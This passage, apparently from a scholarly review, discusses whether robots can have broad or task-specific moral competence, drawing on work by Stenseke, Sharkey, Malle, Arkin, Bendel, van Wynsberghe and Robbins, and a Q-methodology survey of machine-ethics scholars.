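Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He seems to be right, but the proofs concern only exact or guaranteed answers to every possible version of a problem, including the worst. Any computer can handle sixty-four plans, and Stenseke himself notes that intractability hardly matters when there are few options, and that many hard problems become manageable with approximation or extra assumptions about their structure. Somebody still has to decide how good an approximation must be, and calling an ambulance may require a better one than choosing a blanket.

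The results also apply to anything that computes, which probably includes people. A nurse doesn't compare every ordered plan before she helps a man off the floor, yet she may still do it very well. So the mathematics rules out a robot that always finds the best plan, but it is no reason to think robots must be worse than nurses. It favours shortcuts that suit the place where the robot works. In his doctoral thesis, Stenseke likewise recommends developing moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices they are meant to join.

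### What the robots had managed

The best evidence that broad competence is difficult may be the record of attempts to build moral robots. Sharkey's *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2020, first published online in 2017) reviewed both programmed and trained systems. One programmed robot, Winfield's, intercepts other robots before they fall into a hole, but it sometimes hesitated when two needed rescuing at once. Another programmed system decided whether to remind a patient about medicine or report a refusal. There were fewer trained systems. In one, a virtual character learned from stories not to steal drugs from a pharmacy.

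Sharkey found that all of these worked only in narrow domains. She also saw no evidence that any artificial system had come close to having the five components Malle listed. In her view, moral competence is needed in ambiguous situations that require understanding the people involved. Even a robot bartender would face such situations, since it might have to decide who has had enough to drink. She would call the robot at the hole safe rather than ethical.

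This record is about the machines of its time. Sharkey thinks robots are unlikely to understand complex social situations in the near future, but grants that nobody can prove this. Language models have since made it much easier to build a machine that responds sensibly to a description of almost any situation. To defend the 2017 verdict now, a critic would have to show that robots built on these models still fail outside narrow domains.

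Sharkey also rejects the idea that engineers should discover the limits of moral machines by building and testing them. She argues that developers would rather show off a system's strengths, and that the limits are usually obvious anyway. For example, nobody needs to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny to learn that this is a bad idea. Her point is strong for the robot at the hole, which clearly can do only what it is programmed to do, but weaker for a robot that runs on a language model, because nobody can infer such a model's limits from its design.

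Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argues more cautiously that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world. He adds that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure that intelligent machines have good effects on society. These points are hard to dispute, but the lack of a guarantee need not rule out using robots, since hospitals employ nurses without one.

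The roboticist Ron Arkin, whose work Sharkey discusses, centred his case for military robots on a comparison with human failings. He did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, but he was convinced that they could behave better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, has no emotions to cloud its judgement, and is less prone to seeing what it expects to see. These are real advantages, but Arkin had tested his system only in fairly constrained simulations. One of the rules of engagement he cited also permits force against someone who is "about to commit" an act that endangers life. To apply that rule, a robot has to work out what a person intends, which requires the kind of contextual understanding that robots may lack.

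So human failure lowers the standard that a robot has to meet, but doesn't show that any robot meets it. A blind spot in a robot's software also affects every home that has the same model, whereas a nurse's blind spot affects her own patients, and a colleague may well notice it. A robot could therefore match a typical carer on average and still be the riskier choice.

### Sentience and moral personality

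Some philosophers think the whole project of machine ethics fails for a reason that has little to do with context. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Like the sceptic who said a machine without feelings couldn't grasp why punching is wrong, she thinks moral understanding requires experience of pain. In her view, a machine that feels nothing can hold a list of values, perhaps with a number attached to each, but it can't really value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

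This objection, too, does not count against functional competence, and the comparison with zombies supports the case for it. A zombie nurse, by definition, does everything her conscious twin would do, so she gives the right drug at the right time just as often. If zombies are conceivable, then good behaviour and sentience are different things, and a patient could be treated well by a nurse who isn't sentient.

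Real robots aren't zombies in this sense, and they won't necessarily behave as a feeling person would. Sharkey collects some reasons to think that feelings matter in practice. The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces human morality to the biology of pain, attachment and care for one's young. Bonnie Docherty, who opposes autonomous weapons, argues that people sometimes hold back from killing because they feel how grave it is. Jesse Prinz thinks that empathy is biased and that morality can do without it, but that moral judgement needs emotions of some kind. These are good accounts of how people come to behave well, but they don't show that feelings are the only way to get the same behaviour. The feelings that restrain people also come with others, such as fear and rage, that make them less restrained.

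Robert Sparrow's objection in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) concerns what might be called moral personality. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, for whom a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not just for anyone in the same position. Sparrow also holds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If a man asks whether he was wrong to put his mother in a care home, a friend who nursed her own mother for years can tell him with some force that he did nothing wrong. On Sparrow's view, the same words from a robot would lack that force, because it has never had a mother or given anything up for one.

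This doesn't affect whether a robot should hand over a tablet. But some jobs consist partly of consoling, advising, apologising or forgiving, where it matters who is speaking as well as what they say. If Sparrow is right, a robot in such a job could choose the best possible words and still not do what the job requires. A robot with one job can leave these roles to people, but a broadly competent robot would have to fill them too.

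## The case for competence limited to a task

The main idea behind task-specific competence is to leave some roles to people. Its defenders can accept most of what the sceptics say about context, but they reply that engineers should pick a job in which context varies less and build a robot for that job only.

Suppose a robot helps a woman with poor eyesight to cook in her own kitchen. The argument for building a robot like this one, instead of a robot for all of life, runs as follows:

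1. The job limits what the robot can do. It can fetch ingredients, read labels aloud, chop, stir, turn the hob up or down, and speak.
2. The job limits whom the robot can affect, mainly the cook, her guests and anyone who walks into the kitchen.
3. Most norms apply only in certain settings and roles, so a manageable number apply to this robot.
4. People who know the job can therefore list the features that matter morally, such as an allergy, a hot pan or a change of mind about the recipe. They can argue about the right response to each one, and then test whether the robot gives it.
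5. A robot that passes these tests can be functionally competent in the kitchen, even if it would be hopeless at a funeral.

Susan and Michael Anderson's medication robot depends on this kind of list. So do SLEEC rules, which specify what a robot should do when something happens and use "unless" to introduce exceptions.

People have long limited machines in this way. Dennis and Slavkovik point out that industrial robots have been capable of seriously injuring people since at least the 1980s, but they work in a separate space that only trained staff may enter. Developers of AI systems for a single domain could likewise deal with the ethical problems before release. Dennis and Slavkovik think this works less well now, because anyone can buy general-purpose software and hardware and use them for unpredictable tasks in unpredictable places.

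So the argument applies only to a robot with a narrow range of abilities. A machine with two arms and a large language model could do thousands of things in a kitchen, even if it is called a cooking assistant, and its designers have to block most of them.

### Norms that belong to a setting

The third step is an empirical claim, and it matters most because the list in the fourth step will be short only if few norms apply. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) proposed on theoretical grounds that a context activates its own norms in people's minds, and experiments have since tested this.

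In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people photographs of eight everyday scenes: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a public toilet, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. Each person saw four of the scenes and was told what role to imagine, such as a farm worker at the harvest. They then had a minute per scene to type their answers. Some people listed what they were supposed to do there, others what they were allowed to do, and others what they were not allowed to do.

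The researchers took the ten most common answers for each scene and counted how many appeared for that scene alone. This was true of 87.5 percent of the 80 things people were supposed to do and 82.5 percent of the things they were allowed to do, but only 48.8 percent of prohibitions.

A second experiment, with 360 participants, tested recognition. For each photograph, people judged 14 actions one at a time. Seven were common answers for that scene in the first experiment, and seven came from other scenes. People said they were supposed to do 95 percent of the scene's own actions, but also 51 percent of the actions from other scenes. For prohibitions the gap was much smaller, at 83 percent compared with 68 percent.

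These averages hide differences between scenes. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports figures that apparently come from the same experiment. In the library, people accepted 99 percent of the actions permitted there, such as reading and studying, but only 43 percent of the actions from other scenes, which included eating and running. On the jogging path, they accepted 75 percent of the actions from other scenes. A library is evidently stricter than a jogging path, so a robot can learn more about how to act from the library's norms.

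These results support the third step, but less strongly than one might conclude from the figure of 87.5 percent, which is based on what people mentioned first. When the researchers asked directly, about half of the prescriptions thought to belong to other scenes applied after all. The scenes were also very different, and Malle and colleagues note that eight kinds of restaurant would probably have shared more norms than a cave and a boardroom do. Finally, the participants described what people should do, and they might want something different from a robot in the same room.

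If a team asks nurses what a delivery robot must never do on their ward, the nurses will probably give a short list and agree on it less than they would on the robot's duties, as the participants did. Malle and colleagues suggest this is because people usually think of a prohibition only once they consider the forbidden action. But planning software may well evaluate actions that would never occur to a nurse, such as resting a heavy tray on a sleeping patient. The team should therefore ask the nurses about each of the robot's possible actions, which is feasible only if the robot can do a limited number of things.

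Sarathy and colleagues also propose a way to store norms by setting. Each norm has a context, an action, a label for "obligatory" (O), "forbidden" (F) or "permitted" (P), and a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. Two of their examples for a library are:

- [0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⇒ O state(X, quiet)
- [0.3, 0.6] :: in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, talking)

The pair gives the range in which the evidence places the norm's truth. A narrow range near 1 means the norm almost certainly holds, and a wide range means the evidence is thin or mixed. So the robot can be confident that X must be quiet, but not that X may never talk. A robot in a library needs to check only the norms whose context includes "library", which greatly reduces computation. If the robot never leaves the library, its designers can fill in that part of the context themselves.

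The engineering association IEEE gives developers similar advice in *Ethically Aligned Design*, which regards a universal set of norms for all machines as unrealistic. It advises developers to begin by identifying the norms of the community where the machine will work, especially those relevant to its tasks and roles. This takes empirical research, which should continue for as long as the machine is in use. Norms vary even within one nursing home, so the research has to cover vulnerable and under-represented groups as well as the dominant one.

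The IEEE document also limits how far a machine should adapt to one person. A care robot can learn how often a patient wants it to check on him, but it should not learn to use derogatory language about other people, even if he enjoys it.

### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

One of the smallest moral tasks on record is that of LADYBIRD, a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids killing certain insects. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) lays out the robot's decisions as a tree. While vacuuming, the robot checks whether something is in its path. If so, it checks whether the thing is an animal and, if it is, how big. A cat is too big for the robot to suck up, so it is not a problem. A ladybird is small enough, so the robot has to stop and, if the owner is at home, report it. If the thing isn't alive, the tree goes on to other factors.

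The robot would recognise a ladybird by its colour, the pattern of its spots and its overall shape. Bendel wants all three checks because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Numbered notes on each branch of the tree explain the reasons for it, which may be moral, economic or about safe operation. A buyer could read these reasons in the manual and disagree with them. In early 2017, Bendel proposed that students at his Swiss university build a prototype.

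Because the job is narrow, the design's whole moral code fits on one page, and an engineer can test every branch with a few insects and some pizza. But the designer also leaves a lot out. The tree treats a cat as no problem because the danger it addresses is suction, yet the vacuum cleaner in Scheutz's example hurt a cat without sucking it up.

Bendel concludes from the case that the owner's morality is often enough for a machine used in the house and garden. This is his reply to the common objection that moral machines will fail because they would need a global ethics that everyone accepts. Buyers can choose a machine that spares spiders or one that doesn't, much as shoppers choose whether to buy fair-trade coffee.

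This gives a strange account of why the machine is moral, though it seems fine for choosing between two vacuum cleaners. If killing ladybirds for no reason is wrong, the owner's indifference doesn't make it right, and if it isn't wrong, LADYBIRD is just carrying out a preference. The reply also works only where the owner has the most at stake. A care home may buy a robot that its residents live with, and a son may buy one to watch over a mother who doesn't want it.

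### Arkin's narrow missions

Arkin applies the argument for narrow tasks to soldiering, where mistakes kill people. In his contribution to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots* (2015), he proposes "bounded morality within a narrow mission context" as the way robots can outperform soldiers. Allen and colleagues used "bounded morality" to warn that events might not fit the designers' predictions, but Arkin thinks they will if the mission is narrow enough.

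Arkin has some good reasons for choosing the military. Armies have already written down many of the norms in laws of war and rules of engagement. Arkin told Robohub that, because so much is explicit, the logic in such a system need not be deep. The robot also doesn't have to make the decision to kill. It could be a cruise missile that decides when *not* to strike, and a human could override it in flight. A robot can also take risks to protect civilians that no commander could ask of a soldier.

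Arkin expects this to need research over the medium to long term. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes a list of "daunting problems" from Arkin's work, including turning international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form that a machine can reason with in real time.

The obvious objection is that war is not a narrow task. The rules may be explicit, but applying them depends on facts that are very hard to establish, such as whether a man in a doorway is a fighter, a farmer or a fighter trying to surrender. As Dennis and Slavkovik note, Arkin states openly that his research assumes accurate target discrimination "despite the fog of war". This assumption leaves out a large part of the moral problem. In war, unlike in most kitchens, there is also an enemy who benefits from making the robot fail. If the enemy learns that the robot never fires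 near ambulances, they will start using ambulances to carry ammunition.

Arkin could answer that his claim is about particular missions, not war in general. The claim is plausible for a mission like shooting down missiles over open sea, which is a much narrower job than patrolling a town. But such missions are narrow largely because there are few civilians around, so they also offer the fewest chances for a robot to behave better than a soldier would. His argument is weakest for missions like patrolling a town, where the protection he hopes for matters most.

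### Tasks leak

The cooking assistant has no enemies, but it may have to respond to events that are not part of cooking. If the woman slips and hits her head on the counter, a robot that knew only about cooking would go on chopping onions. Its designers could add falls to the list of events it handles, but then a tea towel might catch fire, a neighbour's toddler might reach for the handle of a pan, or the woman might mention that she has hardly eaten since her husband died.

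All of these things happen in kitchens, and the objection is that restricting a robot's purpose does not restrict what happens around it. Once the designers have covered all these events, they have built something close to a general carer, and the argument from narrow tasks has lost its main advantage.

People would reasonably expect the robot to help the woman, even if one could argue that her fall is outside its job. Unlike a toaster, it can see her and phone someone. A robot that ignored her would not be doing what morality requires. Some emergencies are also partly caused by the robot, which may have lit the hob or spilled the oil she slipped on.

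How much a robot must handle outside its task depends on where it works. A robot in a factory cage meets almost nothing outside its job. A hospital ward has visitors and accidents, but also staff to deal with them. Private homes are probably the worst case, because people do all kinds of things there, often alone. The case for task-specific competence is therefore much stronger for some tasks than for others, and how much the robot must handle outside the task may matter more than how simple the task sounds.

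Somebody also has to judge when the robot has left its task. If the designers do it in advance, they must again predict what will happen. If the robot does it, it needs some of the sensitivity to context that the narrow job was supposed to make unnecessary. Smoke or a person on the floor is a fairly clear signal, but the robot would find it harder to notice that the woman has asked for the salt three times and may be confused. Malle and colleagues concede that nobody knows how people tell one context from another, so engineers have no human method to copy.

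Even within a fixed setting, norms can vary from one area to another. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* describes two robots that observe the same library and each learn a norm that holds in part of it. One concludes that talking is forbidden, while the other, which has seen a group talking at the checkout counter, concludes that it is allowed.

A narrow design may also overlook people who are not its users. The designers of a pavement delivery robot will think hard about the customer and the shop, but they may never have asked what happens when the robot waits on the only ramp at a crossing and a man in a wheelchair needs it. He is not a customer, so the task description doesn't mention him. IEEE's advice to include under-represented groups would help, but only if the developers count passers-by as part of the community.

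Robots in fixed roles have not yet shown that a narrow task is enough for moral competence. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, mentions robots that deliver medicines and survey battlefields, but judges that artificial agents still fundamentally lack social and moral competence and argues that they need to be able to learn and reason about norms and values. This counts against the view that a narrow job automatically makes a robot competent, though it may still make competence easier to build. Most machines in such jobs were never given a list of morally relevant features, so their shortcomings don't refute that claim.

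### Stopping, handing over and widening the task

Defenders of task-specific competence reply to the problem of leakage that a robot only needs to recognise when something is outside its task and respond safely enough, usually by stopping and fetching a person. Similarly, a cook who knows no first aid can still turn off the gas and call an ambulance.

Stopping is not always safe. If the cooking assistant freezes with oil on the heat, it may cause the fire it was meant to avoid. Scheutz's warehouse robot injured a worker by stopping. But designers can work out a safe way to stop for each stage of a job, such as turning off the hob, putting down the knife or moving away from the door. This list is short enough to test in full, and it is much easier to write for a robot that cooks than for one that might be doing anything.

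Handing over is more promising, because it brings in someone with broad competence. IEEE recommends that a machine ask the community for guidance when its uncertainty about the norms passes a critical threshold. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) doubt that either learned preferences or explicit norms inside the robot will be enough among real people, and suggest that the reasoning may have to be distributed. But asking helps only if the robot recognises that it needs to ask and someone can answer, and Rob's supervisor could not.

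False alarms are a further problem, even when the robot's check is accurate. Suppose the cooking assistant checks 1,000 ordinary moments a day, and something truly outside its task happens once in 100 days. If its check catches 99 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary moments, then over 100 days the robot will call for help about 1,000 times unnecessarily and about once for a real case. Whoever takes these calls will soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the threshold for calling would reduce the false alarms, but the robot would miss more emergencies.

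The figures are invented, and a real robot could do better by combining several signals or by asking the woman before calling anyone. They still show that "ask a human when in doubt" is a demanding specification. To rely on it, a team needs to measure how often the robot asks and how often it should have asked but didn't.

The last reply is to widen the task in stages. A robot starts with a small job and a lot of supervision, and its makers study every call for help. If falls keep coming up, they add a response to falls, test it and release the robot again. Malle and Scheutz similarly suggest giving a robot only jobs that need the abilities it has already shown. The advantage of widening the task in stages is that people learn about gaps from supervised failures instead of having to imagine them all beforehand.

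Adding competence one task at a time has a limit, though, because each new task can interact with all the earlier ones. For example, the phone may ring while the robot is cooking with hot oil. Four tasks form 6 pairs and ten form 45, so testing each task alone covers a smaller share of what can go wrong as tasks are added.

Widening in stages would also provide evidence on whether broad competence is possible. If robots need less help each time they move into a new kind of home, they are learning something general, which weakens the sceptics' case. If every new home brings as many surprises as the last, engineers should keep the tasks small. In the meantime, a robot that responds to anything unusual by turning off the hob and phoning someone makes very few moral decisions of its own, and some critics of machine ethics think it should never make more.

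## Whether robots should make moral decisions at all

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons machine ethicists have given for building artificial moral agents and find all of them inadequate. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about the morality of a situation, beyond questions of safety and security, without real-time input from a person. This is roughly what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent.

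They don't object to robots in hospitals or armies, and they leave open whether anyone could build a moral agent. They think safety features and restricted settings already provide the practical benefits sought from moral robots. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills until machine ethicists find better reasons for building them.

Even if every reason for building moral robots failed, that alone wouldn't justify a moratorium. Companies sell plenty of things that nobody has a good argument for, and the usual ground for stopping them is evidence of harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention some possible harms, for example that people may believe a "moral" robot cares about them, or may lose moral skills they no longer practise. The case for a moratorium depends on how likely these harms are.

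Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* answers the critique reason by reason. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) does the same, but its eight contributors write separately and often disagree with one another.

### Inevitability

Some machine ethicists argue that robots will inevitably have to make moral decisions because they are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having to make moral decisions. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether a heart attack is likely. Lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

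They also attack Scheutz's claim that any everyday decision can turn into a dilemma. If every machine that might harm someone needs moral reasoning, and leaking personal data counts as harm, then an internet-connected kettle needs it too. Formosa and Ryan agree that giving a kettle moral reasoning would be absurd, but they think this shows only that some machines should stay simple. Others may need moral reasoning because they can't consult anyone in time, such as a self-driving car that is about to crash.

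The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies more convincingly that Corti does only part of a job. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, a machine that does the whole task takes over the judgement as well. This seems right, but people can still decide not to automate the whole task. Fossa doubts that they will decide this on purely moral grounds. He may be right, but this is a prediction about companies and customers, and it doesn't show that anyone should build the machines.

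Winfield, who builds ethical robots, sides with the critics here. In 2019 he knew of only a handful of explicit ethical agents, all laboratory prototypes, and he did not think selling them was inevitable. Poulsen, who works on care robots, also rejects inevitability and argues instead from need, because there are too few human carers. The shortage is a good reason to want care robots, but whether they should make moral decisions is a separate question.

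### Complexity

Allen and colleagues and Scheutz argue that robots need moral competence because their designers can't predict everything they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the situations a robot can encounter. Google's AlphaGo may surprise its designers with every move, but this is harmless because it can only play Go.

Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan illustrate with a dishwasher. It washes dishes inside a box, so it never has to avoid hitting anyone. The equivalent for self-driving cars would be zones with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people at risk from human drivers everywhere else, and that an animal could still get in or a car could break down. Envelopment looks even less promising for care robots, since their job is to deal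 with the person the box would keep out.

Susan and Michael Anderson defend the argument from complexity. They reply that a robot whose behaviour all comes from a learned ethical principle can behave well even in situations nobody anticipated, and say they have observed this in their own projects. Winfield is unconvinced that complexity gives any special reason for moral machines, because every robot is somewhat unpredictable in a world with people. If moral robots ever became practical, he would want them to pass tougher tests than other robots.

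### Public trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists hope that people will trust robots more if the robots have morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask who or what the public is supposed to trust. An algorithm would have to be open to inspection, designers would need a code of conduct, and a development process would need standards and certificates, but none of these requires a robot that reasons about ethics.

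The defenders mostly concede this point. Formosa and Ryan think moral reasoning could make a robot either more trustworthy or less. People might understand its values better, but its behaviour might be harder to predict, and it might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good. Winfield notes that nobody has run the field trials that would settle the question. He prefers a robot that can explain itself, so that an old woman can ask it what it would do if she fell.

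The next reason is that a moral robot could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. For example, a car's breathalyser could stop a woman who has been drinking from driving away from a violent partner. It is also unclear whether a robot should bring an old man a fourth glass of wine when he asks for it.

Formosa and Ryan answer that a simple breathalyser can't take the violence into account, so it is hardly an improvement on a machine that can. A relative would usually bring the wine, out of respect for the drinker's choice. The philosopher Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. If it is just an extra pair of hands, it should fetch the wine, much as a grabbing stick picks up whatever its owner reaches for. A robot that looks after the drinker's health should probably refuse, unless he is dying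 and the aim is to keep him comfortable.

These answers show that hard cases can have sensible solutions, but the solutions depend on facts that a robot may not have. A breathalyser can't detect domestic violence, and a driver could lie about it. Poulsen favours moral robots elsewhere but would not make the breathalyser a moral robot. Moral robots also create a new opportunity for misuse. Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code.

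### Better reasoning and better theory

Robots could be more impartial and consistent than people, so they might reason about morality better, much as Arkin thinks they could behave better than soldiers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" assumes a standard of moral truth that people can know. Consistency helps only if the robot is consistently right. If good moral reasoning is part of a good human life, handing it over to machines could also be a loss, even if the machines are good at it.

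Their demand for a standard is too strong. People judge that one nurse treats patients better than another without first settling whether there are objective moral truths. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas similarly argues that people already agree enough about human rights to give a robot some guidance.

The case for letting robots make moral decisions is also weak. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that must either hit a child or swerve into a tree and kill its passenger. A human driver would react on instinct, whereas the car might have time to take moral considerations into account, which they think makes its decision morally better. That doesn't follow, because a machine can take the right considerations into account and still weigh them badly. Winfield says his own experiments with a robot facing a dilemma did not support the idea that robots resolve dilemmas better than humans.

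One objection is that people would lose their moral skills if robots made moral decisions for them. Formosa and Ryan reply that people could still practise these skills with friends and family and in elections. This is reassuring if robots take over a few decisions, but less so for a nurse who works throughout her career with machines that make most of them.

The last reason is that trying to build moral machines teaches people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how humans reason. But a machine could still help to improve the theories. Formosa and Ryan report that the Andersons claim to have found a previously unstated principle of medical ethics by extracting it from experts' judgements. Learning about morality may be a good reason for research, but it is not a reason to sell robots, so it doesn't count against the proposed moratorium.

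### Preventing harm, and the patient who refuses

The most important argument for moral robots is that they would do less harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers have always had other ways to prevent harm. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is to stop robots from hurting people, they say, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe rather than moral.

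Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which they think safety is not enough:

- The robot could allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river.
- It has to choose between the safety of different people, as a robotic triage nurse would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

Fossa gives a clear example of safety conflicting with another value. A very ill patient, whose judgement is unaffected, decides to stop eating and let herself die. Her robot carer goes on feeding her, gently and without injuring her. Nothing unsafe has happened, but many people would think the robot was doing something wrong.

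Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that a well-designed robot would stop. Its designers could program it never to feed a patient who refuses, and to call a doctor if she refuses twice. But to write these rules, the designers have to make an ethical decision about how much her consent matters compared with her survival. So safe design would lead the robot to do the wrong thing unless "safe" includes respecting a patient's refusal as well as not injuring anyone, and in that case safe design includes a lot of ethics.

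The most defensible version of the critique is that people should make the moral decisions, either in advance or on the spot, and robots should carry them out. In Moor's terms, the robots would be implicit ethical agents. Rosas thinks this is enough for care robots with a limited job, as long as their rules respond to what the patient says, though perhaps not for a robot meant to make a patient feel loved.

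Such a robot might behave exactly like one that calculates how to balance consent against safety. The podcaster Ben Byford concludes that whether to call this ethics or safety is just semantics, and he is mostly right about the label. One of Formosa and Ryan's simplest moral agents is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. A programmer could make that moral decision herself and write the rule in a few lines.

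The difference matters in cases the designers didn't consider. Suppose the patient refuses food in the morning, asks for soup at noon and then pushes it away. A robot with fixed rules follows its default, such as calling a nurse. A robot that weighs consent against safety works out its own response, which nobody has checked and which could be better than the default or much worse.

Poulsen would combine the two methods. In his example, an impatient user can take control of an autonomous wheelchair and choose its speed, but if he is about to hit something, the wheelchair locks him out and takes over. The robot adapts to the user's values as long as he is safe. This works well for wheelchairs, but taken literally, the rule that safety always comes first would have the robot keep feeding Fossa's patient.

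The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Formosa and Ryan want a robot to make moral decisions only where handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Even some of those cases may not need a robot that weighs values. Rosas, for example, thinks that the law should settle what self-driving cars do in unavoidable crashes, and that the cars should simply comply. The remaining dispute is over how many urgent cases nobody could have settled beforehand.

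### Who answers for the choice

With Corti, the operator is responsible for the decision. The Andersons blame an ethical robot's mistakes on the people who design and build it. They are glad that robots lack the qualities needed to be responsible, partly because they don't want machines that can choose to act unethically.

Formosa and Ryan see two main dangers. People tend to treat robots as if they were responsible, so they may blame the machine and excuse its makers. There may also be a "responsibility gap" if a robot decides too much by itself for its makers to be fully responsible but can't be held responsible itself. They suggest closing the gap by law, for example by making owners or manufacturers liable and requiring users of self-driving cars to pay into an insurance scheme. Dog owners can similarly be liable when their dogs bite someone without being told to.

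Insurance settles who pays, but people who have been hurt often also want an explanation. If a daughter asks why the robot let her mother go hungry, a designer who wrote a rule about refusals can tell her why he wrote it. But if the robot learned to weigh consent from thousands of examples, he may only be able to tell her how he trained it. The Andersons try to avoid this problem by having the robot act on a principle that people can read, along with the clear cases that led to it. So someone can still answer for a robot that weighs values, but only if its designers plan for this from the start.

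### How researchers divide when asked

Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, used Q-methodology to study scholars' views. Participants rank all the statements against one another, rather than rating each separately as in an ordinary survey, and the researchers then look for groups of people with similar rankings.

They collected 203 statements from academic and popular articles and cut them down to 45. Between June and December 2020 they invited 277 scholars who had published on AI ethics, and 50 completed the task. Each scholar placed the statements on a grid from −5 (most disagree) to +5 (most agree), with only a few places at the ends and more in the middle. The analysis produced five perspectives:

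- *Machine Ethics: The Way Forward* holds that machines capable of ethical reasoning are unavoidable, and that developing them will improve people's understanding of morality.
- *Ethical Verification: Safe and Sufficient* holds that no algorithm can capture ethics, and that people should check machines for transparency, accountability and predictability.
- *Morally Uncertain Machines* holds that machines need human values and should be unsure about morality, since a powerful machine committed to the wrong principles could behave terribly.
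- *Human Exceptionalism* holds that computers lack the understanding and free will that moral agency requires.
- *Machine Objectivism* holds that machines could be better moral agents than humans, because they are free of irrationality and emotional turmoil.

One statement in *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* says that safety features, codes of conduct, certification and clear limits on where machines operate are sufficient to ensure that machines won't hurt humans. In the paper's supplement, all five perspectives scored it negatively, between −2 and −5. These scores don't necessarily reject van Wynsberghe and Robbins's critique, because someone could think such measures work well and still doubt that they "ensure" safety. One participant compared them to the measures used in air travel, which have made accidents very rare without eliminating them.

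Another statement, that we need inherently safe and law-abiding machines, not full ethical agents, split the perspectives. It scored +3 in *Ethical Verification* and +4 in *Human Exceptionalism*, but −2 or −3 in the other three. *Machine Objectivism* was the only perspective to include the view that developing moral agents prevents machines from hurting people. So scholars can doubt both that safety measures are enough and that moral machines would do better.

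All five perspectives agreed to some extent that artificial agents have a long way to go before they can replace human judgement in difficult moral situations. None rejected the statement that methods for implementing morality should be context-specific. The perspectives differed sharply on whether an algorithm can capture ethics.

The study identifies scholars' views but doesn't measure how common they are. Martinho and colleagues warn against estimating how many scholars hold a view from the number of participants whose rankings define it, which was 13 for the first perspective and 3 for the last. The invited scholars also chose whether to take part, and they answered about two years before the release of ChatGPT, so some may have since changed their minds about how far away these machines are.

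On how far moral competence can reach and how norms should get into the robot, individual researchers stand roughly as follows:

| Researcher | How far should or can competence reach? | How should norms get into the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz | Flexible competence within a role | Explicit norms, partly learned from people |
| Sharkey | Narrow domains, away from situations that demand moral competence | Through design for safety |
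| Arkin | Narrow military missions | As constraints from the laws of war |
| Stenseke | Never perfect, but possibly good enough | "Bottom-up", to fit human practices |
| van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Robots don't need moral reasoning | Through safety features and restricted settings |
| Formosa and Ryan | One domain now, perhaps many later | By rules, learning or both |
| The Andersons | Domains where ethicists agree | As a principle learned from clear cases |
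| Poulsen | Situations fixed in advance | Safety first, then the user's values |
| Winfield | Simple laboratory robots so far | By predicting the consequences of actions |
| Fossa | Any fully automated task that takes moral judgement | As agreed values in code, if that is possible |
| Neely | General-purpose machines will need it | As principles, without waiting for full agreement |
| Rosas | Broad, once AI reaches human level | By fixed rules now, guided learning later |
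| Byford | Wherever humans can't react in time | By decision trees, fixed rules and learning |

Most people who would let robots make moral decisions today would limit those decisions to particular tasks or situations. Whichever method a robot uses to decide, it needs the right information about what is happening. Even a robot that only follows a rule about refusals has to recognise that a patient who turns her head away from the spoon is refusing.

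## Whether machines notice what matters morally

Recognising a turned head as a refusal takes moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. People who hope for broad competence expect machines to have this ability, while sceptics expect them to miss some of those features. This is a factual dispute, and researchers have started to test it, mostly by giving LLMs written stories.

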